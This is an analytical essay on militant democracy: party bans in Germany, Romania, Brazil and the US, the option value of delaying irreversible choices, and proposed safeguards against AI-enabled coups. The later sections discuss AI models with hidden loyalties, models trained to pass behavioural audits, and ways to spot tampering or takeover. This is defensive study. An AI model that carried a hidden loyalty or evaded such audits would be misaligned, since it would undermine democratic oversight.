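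Germany has rarely used these powers. The court has rejected all four applications to make someone forfeit rights, and it has banned only two parties, a neo-Nazi one in 1952 and the Communist Party (KPD) in 1956.

In the KPD case, the judges held that a party is unconstitutional only if it both rejects the constitution's principles and has an actively combative, aggressive attitude toward the existing order. It need not have any prospect of success. The court banned the KPD although it had won just 2.2 percent of the vote in 1953.

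In 2017, the judges declined to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), although they found that it was working to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state based on ethnic descent. They now also required concrete and weighty signs that a party might succeed, and the NPD was too weak. The KPD would probably have avoided a ban under this test. Lawmakers responded by letting the court cut off public funding to parties with such aims even if they are weak, and in 2024 the court did this to the NPD's successor for six years.

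The 2017 test prevents bans on parties that pose no danger, but it also means the court can't ban a party until it has become dangerous. By then the party may have millions of voters and perhaps control a state government.

### The dispute over the AfD

Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, came second in the 2025 federal election with almost 21 percent of the vote. It is clearly strong enough to meet the 2017 test, so the legal dispute is about its aims.

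Germany's government and either chamber of its parliament can apply for a ban on the AfD, but none had done so by early December 2026. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Bei der IMK steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026) describes why many Christian Democrats prefer to wait. The domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as right-wing extremist in May 2025, but in February 2026 a court in Cologne largely granted the AfD's urgent request against the classification. The main hearing begins on March 10, 2027. The party has won Saxony-Anhalt's state election, and its candidate Ulrich Siegmund will stand for state premier in the regional parliament on December 8.

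Lawyers disagree about whether an attempt to ban the AfD would succeed. In June, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, published an opinion of about 1,500 pages that found the party unconstitutional (*Bundestagsabgeordnete drängen nach Gutachten auf AfD-Verbotsprüfung*, 2026). The experts had studied the party's programs, parliamentary motions and statements by its officials, and they rated the chances of a ban as good (Abendzeitung, *Gutachten*, 2026). More than 1,000 jurists then called for proceedings to begin at once (n-tv, *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*, 2026). But Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, thinks a ban has no chance and calls the attempt unwise (n-tv, *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte*, 2026).

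Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* reports that two prominent politicians, the Green premier Cem Özdemir and the Social Democratic defense minister Boris Pistorius, proposed narrower proceedings against the AfD's "völkisch" wing, which defines the nation by descent. The proceedings would focus on four eastern state branches. Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democratic premier of Germany's largest state, asked for a joint federal and state group to examine all the legal options, and Gordon Schnieder of Rhineland-Palatinate has since called for one too (*Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* (2026)). In a May poll, 47 percent of Germans opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one.

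Even if the government applied as early as January 2027, a case that took as long as the NPD's would not produce a ruling until early 2030, a year after the next federal election is due.

### Romania, Brazil and the United States

On December 6, 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election, two days before a runoff that Călin Georgescu might have won. Georgescu, a little-known nationalist who reported no campaign spending, had come first in the opening round in November. The court had initially confirmed that result, but then the president released intelligence reports about a coordinated TikTok campaign. The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun in May 2025, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won.

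The evidence for foreign involvement was thin when the court ruled. The Venice Commission warned in January 2025 that a court shouldn't annul an election on classified intelligence alone. The court may have been right about the campaign, but voters had little way to check.

Brazil's judges had far better evidence, because they were judging what Jair Bolsonaro had done as president. In June 2023, the electoral court barred him from office until 2030 for using a meeting with foreign ambassadors to spread false claims about the voting system. In September 2025, a panel of the supreme court convicted him of plotting a coup after his election defeat and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. He began serving the sentence that November, and in December he named his son Flávio as his candidate for the 2026 presidential election. His family could therefore still claim to lead the movement after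 the courts had removed him.

The US Constitution has a similar rule. Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, bars people from office if they swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. Colorado's supreme court applied it to Donald Trump in December 2023 because of the attack on the Capitol. In March 2024, the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that states can't enforce the clause against candidates for federal office. Five justices added that Congress has to pass a law on how to enforce it, but the other four thought the court didn't need to decide that question. The US Supreme Court never ruled on whether Trump had engaged in insurrection, and he won the election that November.

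| Case | Start | Decision | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KPD | Application, November 1951 | Ban, August 1956 | 4 years and 9 months |
| NPD | Application, December 2013 | No ban, January 2017 | 3 years and 1 month |
| Georgescu | First round, November 2024 | Annulment, December 2024 | 12 days |
| Bolsonaro | Meeting with ambassadors, July 2022 | Ineligibility, June 2023 | 11 months |
| Trump | Attack on the Capitol, January 2021 | Allowed on the ballot, March 2024 | 3 years and 2 months |

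Both German cases took longer than the 18 months Hitler needed to consolidate power, so a ban is useful only if somebody applies for it years before the party can win. Romania's court acted fast enough to stop almost anyone, but its speed is the main reason people distrust the decision.

### Must a democracy accept its own defeat?

In a 1932 essay, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued that a democracy that uses force against a majority of its own people has stopped being a democracy. Whoever decides which majorities don't count holds the power that was supposed to belong to the voters. Kelsen wanted democrats to stay loyal to their principles even as their democracy fell, in the hope that the ideal of freedom would one day revive.

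One reply is that future voters count too, and a majority that abolishes elections takes away the next majority's right to change its mind. Kelsen's hope that democracy will revive also depends on how reversible the loss is. Democracy did revive in West Germany, after a world war and an occupation. If a ruler with an automated army could rule forever, it would not. This doesn't answer Kelsen's point about who decides, but it does make the consequences of accepting defeat far worse.

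Kelsen's dilemma is also rarer than it sounds, since few would-be autocrats have a majority before they take power. The Nazis never won one, even in the unfree election of March 1933.

The political theorist Alexander Kirshner gives a more careful defense of restrictions in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014). He argues that antidemocrats keep their right to take part in politics, so restricting them always does some wrong. In his view, a state may intervene only to stop them from violating other people's democratic rights, and it should aim to bring them back into ordinary politics. The case against Bolsonaro is easy to justify under this standard, but banning a party for its program alone is not. Another theorist, Jan-Werner Müller, gives more weight to a party's aims and would allow restrictions on those who try to permanently shut part of the people out of politics or who systematically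 attack their dignity. That standard fits the German argument about the AfD better, but judges would have to predict what a party would do in office.

Predictions that a party will end free elections are often wrong. Suppose that one in twenty radical parties with a chance of power would do so, and that judges recognize 90 percent of these but wrongly condemn 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 such parties, they would ban 45 that were dangerous and 95 that weren't. If they required stronger evidence, they would ban fewer parties wrongly but miss more of the dangerous ones.

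Incumbents can also misuse these powers. The historian Udi Greenberg connects Loewenstein's ideas with the American camps that held Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin Americans during the Second World War, according to e-flux Conversations' *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US*. In 2024, Venezuela's government kept its strongest opponent, María Corina Machado, off the ballot, and Thailand's constitutional court dissolved the party that had won the most seats a year earlier. Autocrats would probably exclude rivals even without a theory of militant democracy, but an existing law makes it easier and gives them a respectable justification. Leaving the decision to judges helps only while they remain independent, and both Fidesz and Law and Justice targeted their countries' constitutional courts early.

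Other critics think restrictions address the wrong problem. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, describes Loewenstein's theory as conservatism that can itself damage democracy. Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman argued in 2018 that militant democracy relies on elites who distrust ordinary voters, while Kelsen's approach leaves voters with too little protection. Drawing on the Weimar jurist Hermann Heller, they propose a third, "social" model, which would protect democracy by reducing the inequality and domination that turn people against it. These reforms may be worthwhile in themselves, but they take years and would do little against a president who already commands the army.

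Militant democracy also works much better against some threats than others. Ginsburg and Huq (2018), in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, warn that techniques that worked before may fail against slow erosion. In 2010, for example, Fidesz was an established center-right party whose leader had already governed once and accepted defeat, and no German court would have banned such a party.

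A rule barring people who had attempted a coup from holding office would have excluded two of the six rulers whose consolidation took between six months and 18 years. Hitler tried to seize power in 1923 and Chávez in 1992. Both went to prison briefly and later took office legally. Such a rule can be applied without predicting a party's intentions, but prosecutors and judges must be willing to enforce it against a popular person.

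### Do bans work?

Nobody has good evidence on this, because governments don't choose at random which parties to ban. The best-known cases disagree.

| Country | Restriction | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| West Germany | Ban on a neo-Nazi party, 1952 | No far-right party won seats in the federal parliament under its own name for the next six decades. |
| Finland | Ban on the far-right Lapua Movement after a failed revolt, 1932 | A successor party won only 14 of 200 seats in 1933. |
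| Finland | Suppression of communist organizations, 1930 | After legalization, a communist-led alliance won 49 of 200 seats in 1945. |
| Belgium | Conviction of groups tied to the Vlaams Blok for racism, 2004 | The party renamed itself, declined sharply by 2014, then recovered. |
| Turkey | Ban on the Islamist Welfare Party, 1998 | Erdoğan, a former member, won power with a new party in 2002. |

Loewenstein's *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* opens with the example of Finland, whose democracy survived the 1930s. But Finnish conservatives also turned against the Lapua Movement, which may have mattered more than the ban. West Germany also had an economic boom after 1952, and its people remembered where Nazism had led.

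A ban seems to help most when a movement is small and depends on a few leaders, since a broad one can usually re-form under a new name. In Romania, Georgescu and his fellow nationalist George Simion together won about 37 percent of the vote in the annulled first round, and Simion alone won 41 percent in the first round of the rerun. The annulment and the ban may have kept Georgescu out of office, but they didn't reduce support for nationalist candidates. Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, fears that proceedings to ban the AfD would make it a martyr.

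### Restricting tools instead of parties

Germany has also begun to limit what a hostile government could do with its office, without taking any candidate off the ballot. In December 2024, parliament wrote the Constitutional Court's size and its judges' terms into the Basic Law, so a bare majority can no longer pack it. According to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung, the Bundestag recently passed a bill that would let the intelligence services share less information with a state if sharing it would seriously endanger security. The interior ministers also now need the agreement of 13 of 16 states for joint decisions, rather than all 16, so a single AfD minister couldn't block them.

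Davidson and colleagues propose similar safeguards against AI-enabled coups. These safeguards are meant to address the danger that AI systems could be loyal to one leader, have hidden loyalties, or be available only to a few people.

For armies, their basic rule is that nobody should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup alone. A state could divide the weapons among many officers, each commanding a small group. Or it could require several people to approve any order for a large group to act together, with more approvals for bigger changes and perhaps a court veto. More speculatively, they suggest forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home, so only human soldiers could put down an insurrection. They also want a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI behaving as intended.

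An audit for hidden loyalties would have to examine much more than a model's behavior, because the developers could have trained the model to pass behavioral tests. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. Several people should review all the code, and separate teams should control different stages of development. Developers should also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that people can detect tampering. These measures have to work against the company's executives, who have the most opportunity to insert a hidden loyalty.

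Buying from several suppliers protects an army only if the suppliers are independent. If five robot makers all license the same AI model, anyone who corrupted that model would control all five products. Davidson and colleagues therefore want both the AI systems that design the weapons and those that pilot them to come from a range of developers.

By sharing strategic AI, they mean that auditors and legislators from several parties should have systems as good as the head of state's. They would have several government bodies oversee weapons research rather than share it widely. Courts should also help supervise any single national AI project.

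### Do these safeguards escape the old objections?

Rules that bind every winner equally answer Kelsen's objection better than party bans do, because voters can still elect anyone. A president elected on a promise to make the government's AI obey presidential orders could fairly complain that the rules block what the voters chose, but the same is true of any constitutional limit on a president.

An audit that wrongly finds a hidden loyalty delays a purchase, which does less damage than wrongly depriving people of their party. Requiring the army to buy from three companies also makes nobody a martyr, as a ban can. But generals will say that extra approvals slow them down in a war, and Davidson and colleagues accept that a power-seeking leader can more easily remove rules that hurt productivity.

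A government could still use a biased audit to punish a supplier that refused an unlawful order. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which a judge in California called retaliation, shows how a government can use a security rule against a company during a dispute.

An AI system that obeys the law over its operator has the same weakness as a "lawful use" clause in a contract, since a ruler can change the law first. In Hungary in 2011, such a system would have carried out every measure that Fidesz had lawfully passed. The unamendable articles in Germany's constitution suggest an answer, since a system could treat some changes as void however large the majority behind them. Someone would then have to decide whether a disputed amendment was void.

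### Who would guard the guardians?

Davidson and colleagues consider three ways to settle what an AI system should do when the law is unclear, and find all of them dangerous. If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain hidden power. If it interprets the text itself, someone may find an unforeseen loophole. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts have a similar job today, but soldiers would ignore judges who suddenly claimed to run the country, while AI systems trained always to defer to judges would obey them. Davidson and colleagues suggest having AI predict what a committee would decide in good faith, though they admit this is poorly defined. Their firmest advice is to test systems on a huge number of strange and controversial cases before deploying them.

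Brazil's supreme court is a mild example of the same problem. Godoy and Perovano fear that its investigative methods may outlast the emergency. A safer design gives each guardian only the power to block particular actions, not to issue commands. Even a blocking power can do harm if one person holds it. Poland's presidents, for example, have refused to accept judges' oaths.

Having several guardians makes errors less likely if they decide independently. Suppose each official has a 10 percent chance of approving an unlawful order and a 10 percent chance of blocking a lawful one. If an order needs three approvals out of five, the chance of each error falls to about 0.9 percent. But if the president appoints three of the five for their loyalty, the protection disappears. Different bodies should therefore choose the guardians, and no single election should let one party replace most of them.

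Davidson and colleagues concede that a determined leader could still remove many of the safeguards. They expect rules that people already understand and support to be harder to remove, and some, such as contract terms built into the technology, to be impossible for any one person to remove. They also argue that even powerful leaders have a reason to accept such limits while nobody knows who will end up controlling the most capable AI. That reason will weaken once one party controls it. New limits may then need that party's votes, which is the position Loewenstein thought Germany's democrats were in after September 1930.

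## How much is it worth paying to keep political choices reversible?

Audits, extra approvals and limits on weapons delay technology that might do a lot of good. Economists have studied how much delay is worth when a choice is irreversible, first for developing wild land and later for building factories. They found waiting can be better even when a project's expected benefits exceed its costs, mainly because people can learn more while they wait.

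### The value of waiting to learn

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to the French economist Claude Henry, who published it separately in the same year. Suppose a government can develop a wild valley now, develop it later or leave it alone. Development can't be undone, and if the government waits, it may learn that people value the wild valley more than the development. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares average outcomes, so it leaves out the value of learning more before deciding.

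Quasi-option value is the extra value of delaying an irreversible choice when delay brings information. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Let A be the value of going ahead later and B the value of never going ahead. Then

quasi-option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what people can expect if they learn the facts and then pick the better option. The second is what they can expect if they have to pick using averages alone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the difference is never negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

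Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for companies. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through their example of a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year it will sell for either $300 or $100 forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $600 after costs, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. The company should therefore wait, even though building now looks profitable.

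### An AI system that nobody can withdraw

Now suppose that some years before Ilse Maro's presidency, Velmara's parliament considers an AI system that would direct police patrols and choose whom to investigate. All the numbers here are invented. There is a 95 percent chance that the people who control the system will stay within the law, in which case it is worth 10. If they don't, it costs 100, and nobody can withdraw it because it directs the police who would have to shut it down. Adopting it now is worth

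0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

which passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But parliament could instead wait until it knows how the controllers behave, for example by running a trial that it can cancel. Waiting uses up 2 of the benefit, and parliament would then adopt the system only if the controllers had proved lawful:

0.95 × 8 = 7.6

Waiting wins by 3.1.

The two theories give different values for this example. If parliament waited but learned nothing, adopting later would be worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 100, or 2.6. The quasi-option value is 7.6 − 2.6 = 5.0, which is the expected loss that parliament avoids by never handing the system to lawless controllers. Subtracting the average cost of waiting, 1.9, gives Dixit and Pindyck's value of 3.1. Fisher had argued that the two values were equivalent but conceded in 2005 that they are not. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) describes the quasi-option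 value as "the value of learning conditional on preservation". It is also the most that parliament should give up, on average, to find out whether the controllers would be lawless.

Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Adopt now | Wait | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.5 | 7.6 | Wait |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 4.5 | 2.6 | Adopt now |
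| Waiting costs 6 instead of 2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | Adopt now |
| The trial exposes only a third of lawless controllers | 4.5 | 4.3 | Adopt now |
| The chance of abuse is 1 percent | 8.9 | 7.9 | Adopt now |
| Parliament can withdraw the system, which limits the loss to 10 | 9.0 | 7.6 | Adopt now |
| Waiting adds a 5 percent chance that a rival causes a loss of 100 | 4.5 | 2.6 | Adopt now |

Waiting stops being worthwhile once it gives up more than about 5.3 of the benefit. It is the better choice whenever the chance of abuse is above about 2 percent, but the system fails the ordinary test only above about 9 percent. Between those figures, parliament should hold the system back even though it passes the ordinary test.

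The trial is the weakest part of the case for waiting. Controllers who plan to misuse the system have a strong incentive to behave well until parliament can no longer withdraw it, and the trial must expose at least 38 percent of them to be worthwhile. Parliament also learns little from it about later controllers. If each new government has a 5 percent chance of breaking the law, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the next ten will do so, however well the first government behaves.

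Parliament may therefore gain more by making the system removable than by waiting. If it could limit the loss to 10, it should be willing to give up as much as 4.5 for that ability rather than adopt a permanent system. Parliament must be able to withdraw the system even if its controllers try to prevent this, so withdrawal can't depend on police who take their orders from the system.

### Precautions carry risks too

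The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies the same reasoning to public policy. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle", under which people pay a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while they gather information. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes this concern with flexibility from a concern with losing something unique. Both concerns apply to dictatorship, because citizens lose the chance to choose another government and some lose their lives.

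But Sunstein is also a leading critic of precaution. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal. Regulators therefore have to ask how much they should give up for a precaution and what new dangers it creates.

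Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, makes the same criticism of constitutional safeguards. Checks and balances meant to prevent a dictatorship can block so many reforms that, in a crisis, the public welcomes a leader who removes those checks. The evidence is disputed. Some Latin American presidential systems seem to fit the pattern, but those countries may have been less stable to begin with. Turley, a law professor who reviewed Vermeule's work critically, notes that Vermeule calls the possibility "remote".

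The evidence about emergency powers is better. *Autocratization by Decree* examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Part of this increase may come from the wars and economic crises that led to the emergencies, or from rulers who wanted more power and looked for a reason to declare one. Legal limits also catch only some of the abuse. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identified 115 unlawful declarations among 853, so a court that only enforced the constitution would have let most of the declarations stand. According to Vermeule, American judges have often found "clear" authority for emergency measures in statutes that were far from clear, because they feared the consequences of saying no.

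Rulers can also use temporary powers to make permanent changes. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government used emergency measures in 2018 and 2019 to help end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. The constitution required the state government's consent, but the state had no elected government at the time, and a governor appointed by the national government gave it instead.

The same could happen to a government that was trying to prevent entrenchment. Suppose Velmara's cabinet learns that someone has built a hidden loyalty into the army's AI systems and responds by taking emergency control of every data center in the country. That might stop a coup, but it would also give the cabinet exclusive access to powerful AI, which Davidson and colleagues list as a risk factor for coups. Suspending only the affected systems would give the cabinet much less power, but it might leave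 the army unable to defend the country in the meantime.

Delay can also help a worse actor. Alexander Hamilton made this argument in the 1780s against people who wanted to protect American liberty by banning peacetime armies. He said a ban would invite a foreign invasion, which would also destroy liberty. A democracy that holds back its military AI today might similarly lose its lead to a dictatorship. In the example, waiting is ahead by 3.1, so a 3.1 percent chance that delay lets a rival cause a loss of 100 would cancel the advantage.

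This objection is serious, but it is convenient for anyone who wants fewer checks, since there is nearly always a worse actor somewhere. It is a weak argument against delaying a system that only directs Velmara's own police, because no foreign power gains much from that delay. It is much stronger for military AI, or for a developer's most advanced research, if a rival is only weeks behind.

### MacAskill's renewable pauses

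MacAskill proposes that the leading country pause work on the most advanced AI systems for one month when AI starts to speed up its own development. Its leaders could then extend the pause by another month, and later by several. He thinks one country could plausibly do this alone and keep its lead, whereas a ban lasting decades seems much less feasible. Leaders would also decide on each extension with newer information and better AI advice than anyone has now, in effect redoing the calculation for Velmara each time.

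How long they could keep extending the pause depends on their lead. If a country is six months ahead and its rival keeps working at the same speed, a one-month pause and five one-month extensions use up the entire lead. A month's delay could also set them back far more than usual during such rapid progress. To make the delay worthwhile, the leaders would have to use it to learn something specific, such as whether their newest model has a hidden loyalty.

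OscarD, a reader who likes the proposal, thinks people who want AI to develop quickly may see a brief pause as a slippery slope to an indefinite one. Advertising that the pause might grow could therefore make it harder to build a coalition for it, though OscarD doesn't recommend hiding the possibility. The fear of an indefinite pause is reasonable, since MacAskill presents the chance that a short pause becomes a long one as an advantage, and governments have extended short measures many times. France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, kept it for almost two years, and then wrote several of its powers into ordinary law.

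A stricter rule for renewing a pause on AI might reassure the sceptics. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that emergency powers should lapse unless lawmakers approve each extension by a larger majority. Vermeule objects that lawmakers might then grant such powers more freely at first, knowing that a harder vote would follow. That is a danger with emergency powers, but it could be useful for a pause on AI, since it would make the first month easier to approve and an endless halt harder.

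MacAskill applies the same idea to constitutions. Once people have built AI that matches human abilities and shares human values, the leading country would invite every other country to a one-month convention. Delegates would write rules on questions such as who owns resources in space and what rights AI systems have. If a month were too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for one year and then renegotiate.

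Jacob Watts, whose doubts about lock-in escape velocity came up earlier, replies that this describes a world gradually locked in, first for a month and then for a year. Past provisional constitutions suggest he has a point. West Germany adopted the Basic Law as a provisional arrangement until reunification, and Germany still uses it. South Africa did replace its interim constitution of 1993, but the new one had to follow 34 principles negotiators agreed before the first free election. In 1996 the Constitutional Court sent back the elected assembly's first text because parts of it didn't comply.

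Few people regret either outcome, and South Africa's principles helped persuade the outgoing government to give up power. The contents of a temporary world constitution likewise matter more than its expiry date. A one-year constitution that put one council in charge of all military AI would let that council dictate the terms of the next negotiation. If the constitution only barred countries from claiming resources in space, delegates to that negotiation would have about as much freedom as before.

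### When waiting closes options

Keeping options open is worthwhile when a choice is hard to undo, waiting is likely to reveal something that would change the decision, and that information is worth more than what is lost by waiting. The argument is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to adopt a permanent system. When governments choose how much to do, expecting to learn more can sometimes be a reason to do more now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognized. But the case fails when people are very unwilling to let their living standards vary over time, as people who already have too little might be.

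Nobody knows the probabilities for political choices. Vermeule, in *The Constitution of Risk*, argues that people who write constitutions always face profound uncertainty, because theories about the long-run effects of constitutions are so poor. So the break-even figures are more useful than the estimates. Velmara's lawmakers can't tell whether the chance of abuse is 4 percent or 7, but waiting is better in both cases. They may find it much harder to say whether a trial would expose 38 percent of lawless controllers.

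The argument is also not a general reason to delay, since inaction can be irreversible too. When Maro moves the police to her own office, a court that waits for proof of her intentions may find that the police no longer obey it. The court could instead freeze the transfer for 60 days while it investigates. She loses two months if her reasons are honest, and if they aren't, the police still answer to the interior ministry when the court rules.

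## What signs would show that the chance to reverse entrenchment is running out?

A court that freezes Maro's police transfer for 60 days needs to know what signs to look for. Early signs appear while several routes of removal are still open, so people can act on them. Late signs are easier to recognize but mostly confirm a loss. In Germany, the Enabling Act of March 1933 was a fairly early sign, because for the next sixteen months President Hindenburg could still have dismissed Hitler, while the soldiers' oath to Hitler in August 1934 was a late one.

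### How quickly the existing tools react

V-Dem publishes its report on each calendar year the following March. If V-Dem had existed in the 1930s, its report on 1933 would have come out eight months after the Nazis became Germany's only legal party.

Surveys show changes faster. Since 2017, Bright Line Watch has asked political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, then to 53 that April, and had recovered to 60 by July 2026. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), a new quarterly review, puts government accountability and media freedom in its worst category, "serious concern", and elections in the milder "under pressure".

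In *How will we know when we have lost our democracy?* (2025, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune), the political scientists Steven Levitsky, Lucan Way and Daniel Ziblatt propose a simpler test, which is whether people who peacefully oppose the government face retaliation. They designed it for "competitive authoritarianism", in which parties still compete in elections but the government abuses its power to tilt them in its favor. People often don't notice this change, because tax audits and lawsuits against critics look legal. More than a decade into Hugo Chávez's rule, most Venezuelans still thought they lived in a democracy.

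Their test can pick up trouble before any institution falls, but a simple count of punishments can make things look better when they are getting worse. Once people are too frightened to oppose the government, it has fewer critics to punish. It is better to measure what people have stopped doing. For example, *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt, 2026) cites the share of lawsuits against Trump's executive orders in which top law firms represented the plaintiffs, which fell from about 75 percent in his first term to 15 percent in 2025. The share could also have fallen because many more people sued, so the number of cases each firm took would be better evidence.

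### Can experts be trusted to notice?

V-Dem usually asks five to ten experts to score each question for a country. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng argued that these experts may have made the world look less democratic than it is. Using facts that require little judgment, they found that ruling parties had lost elections about as often in recent years as in the late 1990s, and that leaders weren't evading term limits more often. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are unusually harsh or lenient, but it assumes that their standards stay the same over time. If years of alarming news made them all harsher, scores would fall even if nothing else had changed.

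Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether thinking about democracy worldwide changes how experts rate their own country. They asked half of 334 V-Dem experts about the world first and the other half about their own country first. On a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement), the first group rated their own country's trend at 0.31 and the second at 0.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thinking about the world first did make experts gloomier about their country's restaurants, which the researchers had included as a comparison.

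This is somewhat reassuring, though two of the researchers are V-Dem principal investigators. Question order is also a weak substitute for ten years of headlines, and the result is compatible with an effect as large as 0.11. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng told their critics that they had wanted to provoke a debate rather than settle the question.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators share part of the concern. In a commentary printed with the 2026 report, they call certain conclusions about global decline overstated and point out that scores on the liberal democracy index did not change significantly in 175 of 179 countries between 2024 and 2025. They don't dispute the fall in the United States, which they call the "big story".

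Expert judgment can give earlier warning than objective measures such as election results. An expert can notice a captured election commission years before there is a result to count. Little and Meng accept that democracy declined in Hungary, although in election data its ruling party's victories in 2014, 2018 and 2022 look the same as those of a popular democratic party. A list of specific events, written in advance, partly avoids both the subjectivity of expert judgment and the delay of election results. The prediction platform Metaculus tracks 37 events that would suggest democratic erosion in the United States in 2025 and 2026, and according to Bright Line Watch, 11 had happened by July 2026.

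### Two readings of the United States

V-Dem's liberal democracy index combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. Nord and colleagues report that the American score fell by 24 percent in a year, from 0.75 to 0.57, which took the country from 20th place to 51st. This was the country's largest one-year fall in data going back to 1789. A similar decline took more than four years in Hungary under Orbán and about a decade in Turkey under Erdoğan.

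Congress's power to check the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. Trump also fired inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse, in at least 17 agencies. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization, also put American democracy at its lowest level in 50 years of measurement (Schmitz, 2026, *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds*).

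The midterm elections of November 2026 were the next big test. The day before the vote, CIVICUS's *USA* (2026) warned of an unfair contest, citing aggressive gerrymandering, error-prone citizenship checks and armed agents who had questioned voters. Rivera's *What to expect during the 2026 election season* (2026) said that the president's interference had accelerated but that resistance had kept pace. Democrats then won both houses by wide margins, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale, and take control in January 2027.

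The hopeful reading is that the alarm was overstated. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already found that erosion in the United States was unusually fast but less severe than in most comparable countries, because the deep institutional changes seen elsewhere had not happened. A critic in American Affairs rejects the label "competitive authoritarianism", pointing out that the opposition governs many states and that the economy doesn't depend on direct state control.

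On the more pessimistic reading, the election left the main problem in place. The presidency wasn't on the ballot, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A president who has spent money against Congress's wishes may also ignore its new majority. The result is consistent with what Levitsky and his coauthors wrote in early 2026, that the country had become competitive authoritarian but had not reached a point of no return.

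The administration's heavy defeat in the November 2026 midterms is strong evidence that the electoral route was open then, because an administration that could decide who won would not have chosen to lose. The result is weaker evidence about 2028, when the presidency is at stake. It also doesn't settle whether the United States is still a full democracy, because oppositions sometimes win in competitive authoritarian countries too.

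V-Dem's scores are consistent with both readings. Its experts reassess election quality only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 vote. Much of the fall in the scores also came from a Congress whose majority chose not to use powers it still had. If the new majority uses them and agencies comply, the country had lost more of its will to check the president than its ability to do so. V-Dem won't report on that until March 2028, when it publishes its scores for 2027.

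### Signs specific to AI

Tools that track elections, courts and the press could easily miss a president quietly gaining control of a country's most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues describe the dangers and propose safeguards. Stead and Hobbs list ways AI could entrench power, including "human redundancy" (rulers no longer need people's work or cooperation) and "technological dependency" (a society can't function without its AI systems). Neither work provides measurements for these dangers. The measurements in the table are inferred and untested.

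| Sign | Route at risk | What people could observe | Proposed or inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security work no longer needs human consent | Refusal of orders | How few people would have to agree before armed units could occupy parliament | Davidson and colleagues and Stead and Hobbs name the danger. The measure is inferred. |
| A growing gap between internal and public models | Elections, outside pressure | How much more a developer's internal models can do than those it sells | Both works name unequal access as a danger. The measure is inferred. |
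| Legislatures and courts lose access | Courts and legislatures | Whether they have models as good as the executive's, on accounts it cannot close | Davidson and colleagues propose the access. Its loss as a sign is inferred. |
| Reliance on one supplier | Refusal of orders | The share of government AI that runs on one developer's models, and how long a switch would take | Davidson and colleagues propose several suppliers. The measure is inferred. |
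| Secret changes to a model's instructions | Refusal of orders, courts | A system that no longer matches its stored fingerprint or published instructions | Davidson and colleagues propose the fingerprints. Their use as a sign is inferred. |
| Removal of auditors | All domestic routes | Auditors who lose their access, budget or jobs without a published reason | Davidson and colleagues propose the audits. Their removal as a sign is inferred. |

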